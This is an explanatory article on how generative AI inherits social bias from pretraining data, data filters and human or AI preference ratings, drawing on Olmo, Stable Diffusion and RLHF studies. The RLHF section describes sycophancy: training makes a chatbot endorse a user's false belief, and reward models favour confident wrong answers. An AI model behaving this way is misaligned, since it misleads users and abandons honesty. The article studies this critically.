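# Bias That Generative AI Inherits from People, and the Harms That Follow

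## What models take from people, and what counts as bias and harm

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images, speech or video. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known kind. The program learns from examples rather than from written rules for its answers. Its developers first train it on a huge amount of material that people wrote, drew or recorded for other purposes, then adjust it with examples of good answers and judgements of which answers are good. The original material contains its creators' prejudices, habits and blind spots, which the model can copy.

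Concern about inherited bias predates chatbots. Between 1982 and 1986, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a program that imitated its earlier admissions decisions. The program denied entry to as many as 60 women and members of ethnic minorities a year. The bias had one obvious source, the school's own past decisions. A chatbot draws on far more people, most of whom never meet, and does so at several stages.

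### One chatbot, from web page to answer

Commercial developers publish little about how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes nearly everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents how one family of its models was made, from the raw web pages to the finished assistant.

The first and largest stage is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens this way. This stage produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but does not yet behave like an assistant. Along with grammar and facts, it has learned which words tend to appear near the names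 of which groups.

Most of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so the first human choices to enter the data are those of the people who wrote the pages. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a Stanford survey (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), notes that an active minority of users writes most of the web, and that rich, educated, Western populations are over-represented in this minority. Many of the writers don't know that their words are in a training set.

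Developers also shape a model by choosing which text to discard. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion documents. Rules against spam, adult sites, repetitive pages and any language other than English cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team also trained a small classifier to score each page for quality, using chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations as good examples and ordinary web text as bad ones. The highest-scoring pages could appear in training up to seven times, while the lowest-scoring were left out. Filtering is sensible because it produces better models, but it also means choosing whose writing the model learns from. Filters that use Wikipedia and similar pages as their standard tend to keep text from wealthy, educated, urban areas, according to Ziems and colleagues. A classifier trained on other examples will also favor some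 kinds of writing, though not necessarily the same ones.

Post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant, usually begins with developers pairing questions with good replies and training the model to produce those replies. Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for everyday chat, used about 2.15 million prompts at this stage. About 302,000 came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and about 7,000 came from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project. Where older OpenAI models had written the replies, the team replaced them with new ones from GPT-4.1. Many of the questions therefore came from members of the public, but a commercial model wrote many of the answers, so Olmo indirectly learned whatever OpenAI's staff and raters had taught that model.

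Next, in the classic setup, a rater reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Many of these comparisons make up the preference data. The raters can be few or unusual. Ziems and colleagues report that Peking University built one safety dataset with 28 in-house annotators, while OpenAssistant drew on more than 13,000 volunteers, 89.1% of whom identified as male, with a median age of 26.

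Raters cannot read every answer that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to score answers in their place. It learns from raters' comparisons to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot repeatedly produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Through it, a preference that a few dozen raters happen to share can shape millions of answers.

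Raters, though, follow instructions that other people write. A project manager or a paying client often decides which values the ratings should express. OpenAI's 2024 announcement, *Introducing the Model Spec*, presents the company's rules for model behaviour as guidelines for the researchers and "AI trainers" who work on RLHF. One rule is to assume an objective point of view, and a person has to decide what that looks like. By March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described the spec as a target that the company trains toward and evaluates against.

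Anthropic uses its written values even more directly. *Claude's constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Askell wrote most of the text, a handful of colleagues made large contributions, and several Claude models also contributed. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the document in training to generate synthetic data and rank responses. Ziems and colleagues object that such methods move decisions from many raters to the few people who write the principles and prompt the judging model. They seem right, but the move has one advantage. Outsiders can read a published constitution and argue with it, whereas the private standards of 28 annotators are mostly lost.

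Recent training recipes use fewer human raters. For the roughly 260,000 preference prompts behind Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues relied on GPT-4.1 as a judge and on a rule of thumb that a large model's reply is better than a tiny model's. They trained the chatbot directly on the resulting pairs, without a separate reward model, before turning to reinforcement learning. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe for which Amazon commissioned no new human annotation. It starts with example answers, moves to rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests, and leaves RLHF for last because a preference score is the easiest to game. People's judgements still reach such models indirectly, through the data used to train the AI judges.

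Developers still make the final decisions. The Olmo team found that its machine judge tended to rate longer answers higher, so it limited the difference in length between paired chat replies to 100 tokens. It also capped WildChat at 35% of the preference prompts, citing in a footnote the experience of reading them for a month. It chose the final version partly by "vibe tests", in which staff tried the candidates and judged them by impression.

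### What counts as social bias

The word "bias" has a broad meaning in this literature. Ferrara (2023), in *Should ChatGPT be Biased?*, applies it to systematic misrepresentations and distortions that favour certain groups or ideas, including political slant, weak performance in minority languages and even an outdated training set. Social bias is a narrower term for a systematic difference in how a model describes, serves or judges people according to the group they belong to or seem to belong to. Apparent membership matters because a chatbot often has only a name, a dialect or a turn of phrase from which to infer someone's group.

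Social bias differs from plain error because it affects some groups more than others. Suppose a model marks school essays out of 100 and misses the right mark by up to five points in either direction, at random. A pupil near the pass mark may suffer, but no group suffers more than another. If the model instead marks every essay five points too low, a statistician would call this bias because the average mark differs from the true one, but it still affects everybody equally. The bias is social if essays of equal merit average 70 under English names and 67 under Nigerian ones. Any single mark might look defensible, and the gap would show only across many essays.

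Describing an unequal or varied world correctly is not bias either, though automatic tests for stereotypes sometimes flag accurate descriptions. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023) gives the example of a statement that some population has a high proportion of lactose-intolerant people, which a stereotype detector may flag even if it is true. The problem arises when a model applies a group's average to an individual. A chatbot can correctly report that women in some occupation earn less than men, but it adds to that inequality if it then advises a woman in that occupation to ask for a lower salary than it would suggest to a man with the same record.

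A competent adviser would treat people differently when their membership of a group bears on the task. A question about painkillers deserves a different answer if the person asking is pregnant, and prostate screening is relevant to older men. Group membership has no such bearing on a reference letter. People will disagree about cases in between, such as whether career advice should allow for prejudice the user is likely to meet, and measurement alone will not settle those disagreements.

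### Three kinds of harm

Bias describes what a model does, while harm is something that happens to people. Writers on AI often use "harm" for both, which Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) try to correct in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*. They borrow a distinction from the philosophy of language between an act of speech and its effects. For example, "Can you pass the salt?" is a request, and someone passing the salt is an effect of the request that may not happen. Similarly, producing a stereotyping sentence is a system's behaviour, and the sentence's consequences in the world are separate from it.

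Representational harm comes from how a model portrays a group. For example, an image generator asked for twenty pictures of doctors might show only men. Corvi and colleagues divide the behaviours that cause such harm into stereotyping, which presents the members of a group as alike and as different from everyone else; demeaning, which puts a group down or presents it as an outsider; and erasure, which denies that a group exists or ignores differences that matter to it. On their account, stereotyping can be flattering or neutral as well as negative.

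Allocative harm occurs when a group unfairly misses out on a job, a loan, medical treatment or some other good. For example, a letting agent might ask a chatbot to shortlist tenants, and the chatbot might seldom pick applicants with Arabic names even though their incomes and references match the others'. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) also includes the loss of access to information that people need to take part in society.

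Quality-of-service harm arises when a system works worse for some groups than for others. For example, a man from Glasgow might have to dictate a text message three times before his phone gets it right, while his colleague from London dictates hers once. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* counts this extra effort as a harm, along with people's irritation at using a system that doesn't account for who they are and the loss of a useful tool. Worse service can also lead to allocative harm, such as lower pay when people need the tool for work.

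### Bias without harm, and harm without bias

Ferrara notes that small biases may have massive effects and large ones may have hardly any. If a university group trains a model to rank job applications, finds that it places women well below equally qualified men, publishes the result and deletes the model, the bias is large but nobody loses a job over it. A far smaller gap in a program that screens applicants for a thousand employers could keep many people from being hired. One can therefore infer little about harm from a laboratory test score without knowing who relies on the model's output, and for what.

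Representational harm fits this picture less well. Corvi and colleagues hold that a stereotyping output does harm as soon as the system produces it, by entrenching a social hierarchy, whatever anyone then believes or does. They contrast this with Chien and Danks's view that the harm lies in how such portrayals affect people's thoughts and feelings. The second view is easier to test, because researchers can ask or observe the people concerned, and it allows that a given stereotype may have harmed nobody. On either view, researchers cannot learn the later effects from model outputs alone. To find out whether people withdraw from public debate, for example, they would have to follow people's behaviour over time.

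Harm can also occur without social bias. Suppose ten employers each receive applications from the same 1,000 qualified people, and each rejects half. If the employers decide independently and every applicant has an even chance with each, the probability that all ten reject a given person is (1/2)¹⁰, so about one person in the 1,000 would be rejected by all ten. If the employers instead all use one model that always gives the same application the same result, they all reject the same 500 people. Those 500 may have the same mix of sex, race and age as the full 1,000, in which case a comparison between groups finds no disparity. The reason for their rejection might be as trivial as an unusual page layout.

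This is called systemic exclusion, which means that all or nearly all of the models employers might use reject the same person. The example exaggerates the contrast, since human recruiters share tastes and are never fully independent. But the people rejected are still harmed, and making the model treat groups equally would not help them. A simpler case is a chatbot that gives everybody the same bad medical advice.

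An inherited bias is one that researchers can trace to the training data or to human judgements used in training. A system-generated bias forms through the model's own learning or decisions and matches no bias in the human material. Either kind can be large or small, harmless or ruinous, so knowing where a bias came from isn't enough to tell how much damage it does. Researchers also need to find out how and at which stage human bias gets into a model, what harm it does when people use the model to hire, treat patients or get advice, and how that harm compares with the harm a system produces by itself.

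## Bias learned from training data

Pretraining scores a model only on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Training therefore favors any pattern that raises this score, including patterns in how people write about groups. For example, if web pages follow "The nurse said that" with "she" more often than with "he", a model that makes "she" more probable will score better than one that treats the two words alike. The training procedure does not distinguish this pattern from a rule of grammar or a fact such as the name of the capital of France.

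### How strongly two words go together

Researchers often measure such a pattern by its pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

P(x) is the share of sentences that contain the word x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. If the words occur independently, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0. Each additional bit means the pair appears twice as often relative to chance, and a negative value means it appears less often than it would by chance.

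If a corpus of 1,000,000 sentences has "nurse" in 1,000 of them and "she" in 100,000, chance alone would put both words in 0.001 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100 sentences. If 300 sentences contain both, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words is log₂(300/100), or about 1.58 bits. If "he" occurs in 150,000 sentences, 75 of which also contain "nurse", the number expected by chance is 150, so the PMI is log₂(75/150), or −1 bit. The corpus can have this pattern even if no sentence states that nurses are women and no author believes it.

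With the same numbers, we can calculate how much learning the association lowers a model's prediction penalty. The penalty for each guess is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the right word. Assume that no sentence contains both pronouns, so that "she" makes up 40% of the pronouns in the whole corpus but 80% of those in the nurse sentences. In the nurse sentences, a model that gave "she" a probability of 40% regardless of the word "nurse" would have an average penalty of about 1.2 bits per pronoun. A model that had learned the 80% figure would average about 0.72 bits. Training adjusts the weights to lower the penalty, so it pushes the model toward the stereotype.

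Pointwise mutual information (PMI) misses some of what a model learns, because it cancels out how common each word is. If a corpus mentioned nine men for every woman in every occupation, the PMI between "he" and each job would be close to zero, but a model trained on that corpus would still write mostly about men.

### When stereotypes appear

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated when large language models (LLMs) acquire stereotypes. They tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Most came from two open model families, Pythia and Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The Olmo 2 models had 1 to 13 billion weights.

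Their two main tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, consist of paired sentences. One sentence expresses a stereotype, for example that old people can't learn new tricks, and its partner reverses it, here by saying the same of young people. Nobody asks the model a question. The researchers calculate the probability that it assigns to each sentence, adjust for length, and count the pairs in which the stereotype comes out more probable. A score of 50% means no lean either way. The smallest Olmo 2 model scored as follows on CrowS-Pairs:

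| Point in training | Pairs with the stereotype more probable |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 46.1% |
| 10,000 steps (0.5% of pretraining) | 54.9% |
| 130,000 steps (6.8% of pretraining) | 58.1% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% |
| Finished assistant | 59.7% |

Yahia and colleagues say the model acquired its bias in the first 6.82% of pretraining, but nearly two-thirds of the total increase in bias happened in the first 0.5%. The model was learning basic English during the same period. Across checkpoints, its bias score on CrowS-Pairs correlated at 0.89 or more with its ability to predict the last word of a passage. This is weak evidence of a connection, because any two measures that rise during training will correlate.

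A second comparison is more convincing. For each test item, the team used a large sample of the model's training text to calculate how much more strongly the group word was associated with the stereotyped word than with its opposite, using pointwise mutual information (PMI) within a window of 40 words on either side. They then tested whether the model favored the stereotype more on items with stronger associations in the text, after controlling for word frequency and sentence length. The untrained model showed no such relationship. From step 2,000 onward, the relationship was statistically significant on both tests in Olmo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, and in Olmo it lasted through the later stages. This is what one would expect if models learn stereotypes from which words appear near each other. The evidence is still correlational, because no one removed the associations from the corpus and retrained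 the model.

The change in a score during training is more informative than its absolute level. Before training, with random weights, the same Olmo model scored 56.9% on the gender pairs and 20.7% on the religion pairs. The model had not yet learned any stereotypes, so something in the wording or length of the sentences must have produced these scores. By the end of pretraining, the religion score had more than doubled to 43.2%, which taken alone would still suggest a lean against stereotypes. Stereotype tests of this kind also have other weaknesses.

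### Chance, sources and filters

If bias comes from the training corpus, changing the corpus should change the bias, but testing this requires knowing how much bias scores vary by chance. Yahia and colleagues compared ten copies of a small Pythia model that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The overall CrowS-Pairs scores stayed within 3.9 points of each other. Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged over 19.4 points, but that category has only 72 pairs, so the whole range reflects a difference of 14 pairs. The seed that scored nearest to 50% on one of the two bias tests was not the nearest on the other, which rules out picking a lucky seed as a remedy.

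The team then tested 25 models of about a billion weights each, with the same design and amount of training but different data. Their overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8%. Removing Reddit posts from Dolma, a public training set, moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Removing Flan, a collection of written tasks with answers, lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score but raised the score for physical appearance. A model trained on three parts of one data set and one part of another scored higher on StereoSet than models trained on either alone, rather than in between.

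Filtering for quality had equally inconsistent effects. One filter kept only the 10% of documents that a classifier ranked highest. It raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points on a broad web collection but lowered it by 1.9 points on a collection that was already heavily filtered. StereoSet scores rose in both cases.

Removing a source from the training data can reduce one bias and increase another, because the same source contains descriptions of many groups. Suppose a corpus consists of a forum and a news archive, each with 100 sentences that call somebody bossy and 100 that describe a disabled person. The bossy person is a woman in 80 of the forum's sentences and 50 of the archive's. But many disabled people post on the forum about their jobs and holidays, so only 40 of its descriptions dwell on helplessness, compared with 80 in the archive. Deleting the forum cuts the female share of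 "bossy" from 65% to 50%, but raises the share of helpless portrayals from 60% to 80%. A quality filter does the same thing less visibly, since deleting some writers' sentences gives everyone else's more weight. Its effect depends on whose writing was in the corpus to begin with.

Some of the movement in scores is also probably noise, since each overall CrowS-Pairs score has a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way and the team tested each recipe with a single seed. But the CrowS-Pairs score fell from 59.2% to 52.0%, a shift that is hard to dismiss as noise, when developers kept only the 3% of a collection that a classifier for educational pages ranked highest. The same filter changed the StereoSet score by two points, which is within the margin of error. A strict filter can therefore change a bias score, but a developer who wanted a fairer model could not yet predict which filter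 to use.

### Four faults a data set can have

People often say that a model is biased because its data are biased, which covers at least four different problems. They need different remedies.

Some groups may be scarce in the training data or missing from it. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, examined a set of 400 million captioned web images that developers have used to train image models. They used software to detect nearly 200 million people in the pictures and label each person's apparent gender and race. About 42% looked male and 35% female, with the rest mixed or unclear. Around 28% looked white, four times as many as the next largest group, and the software could not determine race for more than half. Such labels are rough, though the software agreed with human annotators on race almost as well as the annotators agreed with each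 other. Adding more pictures of the scarce groups would help reduce this imbalance.

Training data can also include a group but portray it in a skewed way. Girrbach and colleagues selected images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words. Compared with the full dataset, the share of people in these images who looked Middle Eastern was about three times as large, the share who looked Black was 50% larger, and the White and East Asian shares were 22% smaller. Captions of Middle Eastern people were also the most often negative. Adding more pictures of Middle Eastern men from the same news sites would not fix this skew and could make it worse.

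Some training data are biased because they accurately describe an unjust world. Women make up about 4% of car mechanics in the United States, so a corpus in which 96% of mechanics are men matches the labour market. The admissions records at St George's were also an accurate account of whom the school had turned away. Fact-checking cannot remove this kind of bias. Developers have to make a value judgement about whether the model should depart from the data, and by how much.

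The last fault is in how training text is selected. A filter may throw out good writing by a group even when the web contains plenty of it. The survey by Ziems and colleagues describes filters that favour text from wealthy, urban areas. The remedy is to change the filter, since collecting more text achieves little if the same filter discards it.

The same training data can reflect real inequality and also underrepresent a group. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) searched the Dolma dataset for 220 occupations and found only 28 that occurred more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%. The ranking of jobs by female share resembles the real division of labour, so part of the pattern is accurate. But for most jobs, women's share in the text was lower than their share of the actual workforce, so they were also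 underrepresented.

### Copying or amplifying

A model can reproduce an imbalance in its training data or exaggerate it. Telling which requires three numbers: the share of women among real lawyers, for example, their share among lawyers in the training set, and their share among lawyers in the model's output. If the figures are 40%, 30% and 30%, the data were skewed and the model copied them. If they are 40%, 30% and 15%, the model also exaggerated the skew. Comparing only the first and last figures would reveal a gap in both cases, but not where it arose.

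Thaler and colleagues had the first Olmo model write more than three million short passages about 220 occupations. In the training text, the average occupation was 25 points away from an even split between male and female words. In the base model's output, it was 35 points away, mostly because female words became even rarer. The model seems to have amplified the bias, though the method may overstate the effect because the team discarded generated passages that contained words for both sexes but kept such passages in the training text.

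Most studies of image generators compare only the generated pictures with real-world figures. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and compared them with US workforce figures. On average, women's share of the images was below their share of the workforce by 27.1 percentage points in version 1.5, 27.6 in version 2.1, 31.2 in SDXL and 20.4 in version 3 Medium. Women are 48% of scientists but were 1% to 18% of the scientists in the pictures, depending on the version. These counts rely on labels assigned by software. One of the researchers checked 50 labels and agreed with 48, which is a small check but good enough for gaps this large.

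More surprisingly, 57.6% of the people in images of female-dominated jobs looked male, whereas a model that exaggerated stereotypes would have shown even more women than the workforce has. Version 2.1 showed 22% women among social workers, compared with 82% in the workforce. The generators seem to have a general tendency to draw men that can outweigh the stereotype. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) reports a similar overall excess of men, but in occupations with a female majority, Flux, a rival generator, more often exaggerated the majority, while Stable Diffusion more often reduced it. A single score for "gender bias" would not distinguish these two tendencies.

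Neither comparison includes the training images, so neither can separate copying from amplification. Girrbach and colleagues came closer by comparing images in LAION-400M with generated pictures. For each of more than two thousand words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they measured the share of women among matching images in the dataset and among up to 100 usable pictures generated with two early versions of Stable Diffusion. In a linear fit, the share in the dataset accounted for about 64% of the variation between words in the share among generated pictures. For CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, the figure was between 57% and 71%, depending on the test pictures. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the relevant images showed people who were not white.

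The two-thirds figure measures how well the training data predict differences in the generator's bias from word to word, not how much of the bias was copied. Suppose a generator turns 30% women in the data into 10% in its pictures, leaves 50% at 50%, and turns 70% into 90%. A straight line fits these points perfectly, so the data predict 100% of the variation, even though the generator has exaggerated every imbalance. The unexplained third need not come from the model either, because Girrbach and colleagues counted only direct pairings of a word with a gender and left out indirect ones. They did establish that the training set largely determines which words lean male and which lean female. In the Stable Diffusion test, however, the data they studied did not exactly match the training data, because the developers trained those versions on parts of a larger collection that the researchers expected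 to be similar.

Even with the right data set, the baseline in the training data is hard to determine. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), which examines how the settings used to generate an image affect its bias, gives no such baseline for lawyers because captions differ from the prompts that people type. For example, a data set might have 100 pictures of lawyers, of which 40 show women, with 20 of those 40 captioned "female lawyer". The other 80 pictures are captioned just "lawyer", and 20 of them, or 25%, show women. If a generator then produces 25% women for the prompt "lawyer", it appears to amplify the bias in the full set, where 40% are women, although it has matched the share in the pictures captioned "lawyer".

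### What survives later training

The finished Olmo 2 assistant had the same overall CrowS-Pairs score as the base model because changes in individual categories cancelled out. The score for race fell from 59.5% to 56.3%, while the score for nationality rose from 53.2% to 57.9%. Yahia and colleagues used a method called activation patching to test whether the assistant also produced stereotypes in the same way internally as the base model.

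As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The researchers ran paired sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent, and saved these activations. They then ran the sentences with random noise added to the word that names the group, which disrupts the cue for the stereotype. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one saved activation. If the model's lean toward the stereotype returned, that activation must have carried it.

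The researchers moved activations within each model, then between the base model and the assistant in both directions. In small versions of Olmo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, activations from the other model restored the bias about as well as the model's own. The strength of the bias changed somewhat. For stereotypes about professions, it grew by 14.1% in Olmo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5 and shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. These results are perhaps less impressive than they sound, because post-training had barely changed the weights. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of weights point in the same direction, the base model and assistant scored 0.995 for Olmo 2 and 0.9999 for Qwen2.5.

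Comparing a model before and after post-training does not show what different post-training would have done. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* by swapping the instruction data between two models. They studied 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement such as the framing effect, where a person favours a treatment with a 90% survival rate over one with a 10% death rate. Only a few of the 32, such as stereotyping, concern social groups.

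Researchers trained twelve models by combining two base models, Olmo-7B and Google's T5-11B, with two sets of example instructions and answers, Tulu-2 and Flan, and using three random seeds for each combination. For every bias, they compared a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version that contained a misleading element, and expressed the difference as a score between −1 and 1. If the biases came from the instructions, models trained on the same instruction set should have similar biases, whereas if they came from pretraining, models with the same base should be similar.

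Models that shared a base were more alike than models that shared instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues used a standard measure of how well groups hold together, on which 1 is perfect and 0 means that the groups overlap. Grouping the models by base scored 0.104, grouping them by instruction data scored 0.028, and grouping them at random scored 0.014. The base clearly matters more, but 0.104 is still a loose cluster. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained, which is a useful check because their own twelve models were trained with a less compute-intensive method that adjusts only a small set of added weights.

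The experiment cannot show that the training text itself "planted" the biases, because Olmo and T5 also differ in size and design. It can only trace the biases to the base model as a whole. Some of them also hardly showed before instruction training. On one test of belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, Olmo's score went from 0.04 to −0.32 after that training, and T5's went from −0.03 to 0.50. After the swap, most models based on Olmo still scored negative and most based on T5 positive, which indicates that instruction training brought the bias out but the base model determined its direction.

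### Does debiasing have to happen in pretraining?

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires intervention during pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues say only that such intervention may help, and the evidence better supports this weaker claim.

Developers may be able to remove a bias at a different stage of training from the one in which it formed. The assistants in these tests had gone through ordinary post-training, which aims at helpful answers and correct solutions. This did not change their stereotype scores, but training designed to lower the scores might still work. The experiments with data did not find a reliable way to remove bias earlier. Most changes to the data moved the scores by a few points, often up for one group and down for another.

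The tests also don't closely reflect what users see, because a model may assign a slightly higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite and never write either. Yahia and colleagues also tried multiple-choice questions, but the early checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer, and the smaller models tended to choose particular answer letters regardless of the question. They tested no model with more than 13 billion weights, and leading commercial models are much larger.

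Post-training makes a bigger difference in the text that models write. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had Olmo 3 7B write 9,600 stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the worker's sex. Compared with the base model, the odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preference pairs, and 3.14 times after training on tasks with checkable solutions. If the base model made 40% of the characters in an occupation women, the model after all three stages would make about 68% of them women. Thaler and colleagues had seen a similar jump in the first Olmo family, and some of the résumé tests that Gadhia and colleagues cite find that assistants favour women.

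Post-training increased the number of women who appeared but didn't change the ranking of jobs by gender. Carpenters and mechanics remained overwhelmingly male, and secretaries and nurses female. This is roughly what the sentence-pair tests would lead one to expect. The instruction data don't explain the increase, either. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were of men.

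Some biases barely exist before post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that base models almost never change an answer to follow a biasing cue in the prompt, and that post-training makes the internal signal for such a cue three to five times stronger. Cleaning the pretraining data would do little to reduce these biases. The paper also notes that the makers of Qwen2.5 used earlier assistants to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, so the two stages are no longer clearly separate.

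A fair test would put equal effort into reducing the same bias in two assistants, in the pretraining data for one and in post-training for the other, and then compare what they write. None of these teams ran this test, and few groups outside the big companies could afford to repeat pretraining for a large model.

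## Bias learned from human judgements of answers

After learning from web pages, a model also learns from raters' preferences among answers. Raters may prefer an answer because it is accurate and clear, but also because it flatters someone or repeats what they already believe. The reward model combines all these reasons into a single score.

### From a choice to a score

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, r, and that the gap between two scores determines how often raters choose one answer over the other:

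P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 0.5 higher than another wins about 62% of comparisons, and one that scores 2 higher wins 88%. The gap in scores can also be calculated from raters' choices, because it equals the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. If raters choose answer A 62 times out of 100, the gap is ln(62/38), or about 0.5.

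The reward model, usually a language model altered to output a number, estimates these scores. For each recorded comparison, training adjusts the model's weights to make the rater's choice more probable under the formula. Only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt matter, so adding ten points to every answer to one prompt would not change any predicted choice.

The chatbot then trains to maximise this quantity:

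average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model

KL divergence measures how far the chatbot's distribution of answers has moved from the one it started with. Developers penalise this movement because the reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it learned from. A larger β weakens the penalty, so training optimises more strongly for reward. If training reached the exact optimum, the new probability of each answer would be its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

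Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model endorses it 40% of the time and corrects it 60% of the time. Raters prefer agreement to correction in 62% of comparisons, so every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correcting one. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5β), where β is the strength of the training. At strength 2, the multiplier is 2.7 and the model endorses the false belief 64% of the time. At strength 5, the multiplier is 12.2 and the model endorses the belief 89% of the time. It then corrects the user in only 11% of its answers, even though raters preferred the correction in 38% of comparisons.

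### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison label records which answer the rater preferred but not why. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) points out that if a bias tends to appear in good answers, training will therefore reward the bias too, even if no rater likes it.

For example, a chatbot's well-researched answers about careers might happen to call engineers "he", while its thin answers say "they". Raters who care only about the research will mostly choose the answers with "he". The reward model can predict their choices by detecting good research, the pronoun, or some mixture of the two, and the pronoun is much easier to detect. To separate research quality from the pronoun, the developer would need well-researched answers that say "they" and thin ones that say "he". Replacing the raters with an AI judge doesn't help, since one that assesses only quality will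 make the same choices. Hahm and colleagues found this pattern with both kinds of judge.

Reward models can also score answers on their confidence or length rather than their quality. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, most of them near the top of a public ranking. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began "I'm not entirely sure". Putting the same hedge in front of a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. An older model favoured long answers for their length. Several newer ones, whose makers had selected training data to prevent this, favoured short answers instead, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

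### Who rates, and on whose instructions

Some recent projects recruit far more varied raters than the 28 in-house annotators behind Peking University's safety data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, for which 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India compared answers. Another dataset, PRISM, has 1,500 participants from 75 countries. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work by Ali and colleagues, who found that the demographic mix of the raters and the way developers handled disagreement among them could change the trained model's behaviour.

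There is less evidence on which of a rater's beliefs affect their judgements, and when. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), Democrats, Republicans and independents labelled social-media comments about COVID-19 vaccination. The annotators' politics significantly affected how they classified a comment's subject, but not whether they thought the writer was vaccinated or regretted it. The annotators were labelling comments rather than choosing between chatbot answers, so the study is only weak evidence about RLHF. It suggests that a rater's politics can affect their answer to one question about a text but not to another.

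Raters' choices also depend on their instructions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) examines InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project that helped establish the method. The InstructGPT researchers openly stated that "we are aligning to our preferences". They wrote the labelling instructions, answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. High agreement among raters selected this way is weak evidence of what the public would prefer. The Community Alignment team instead told participants to rely solely on their own opinions. A reward model trained on either dataset would produce "preference scores", but the scores would mean different things.

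Raters can interpret the same instructions differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each could apply their own reading consistently, so testing whether raters repeat their choices would not reveal these differences.

### What happens to the minority

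Even when raters are varied, the chatbot may not reflect their variety, because the usual method pools all their comparisons and fits one score to them. *Hidden Consensus* argues that disagreement often comes from ambiguity or differing values rather than mistakes, so this method can turn several acceptable answers into a single target.

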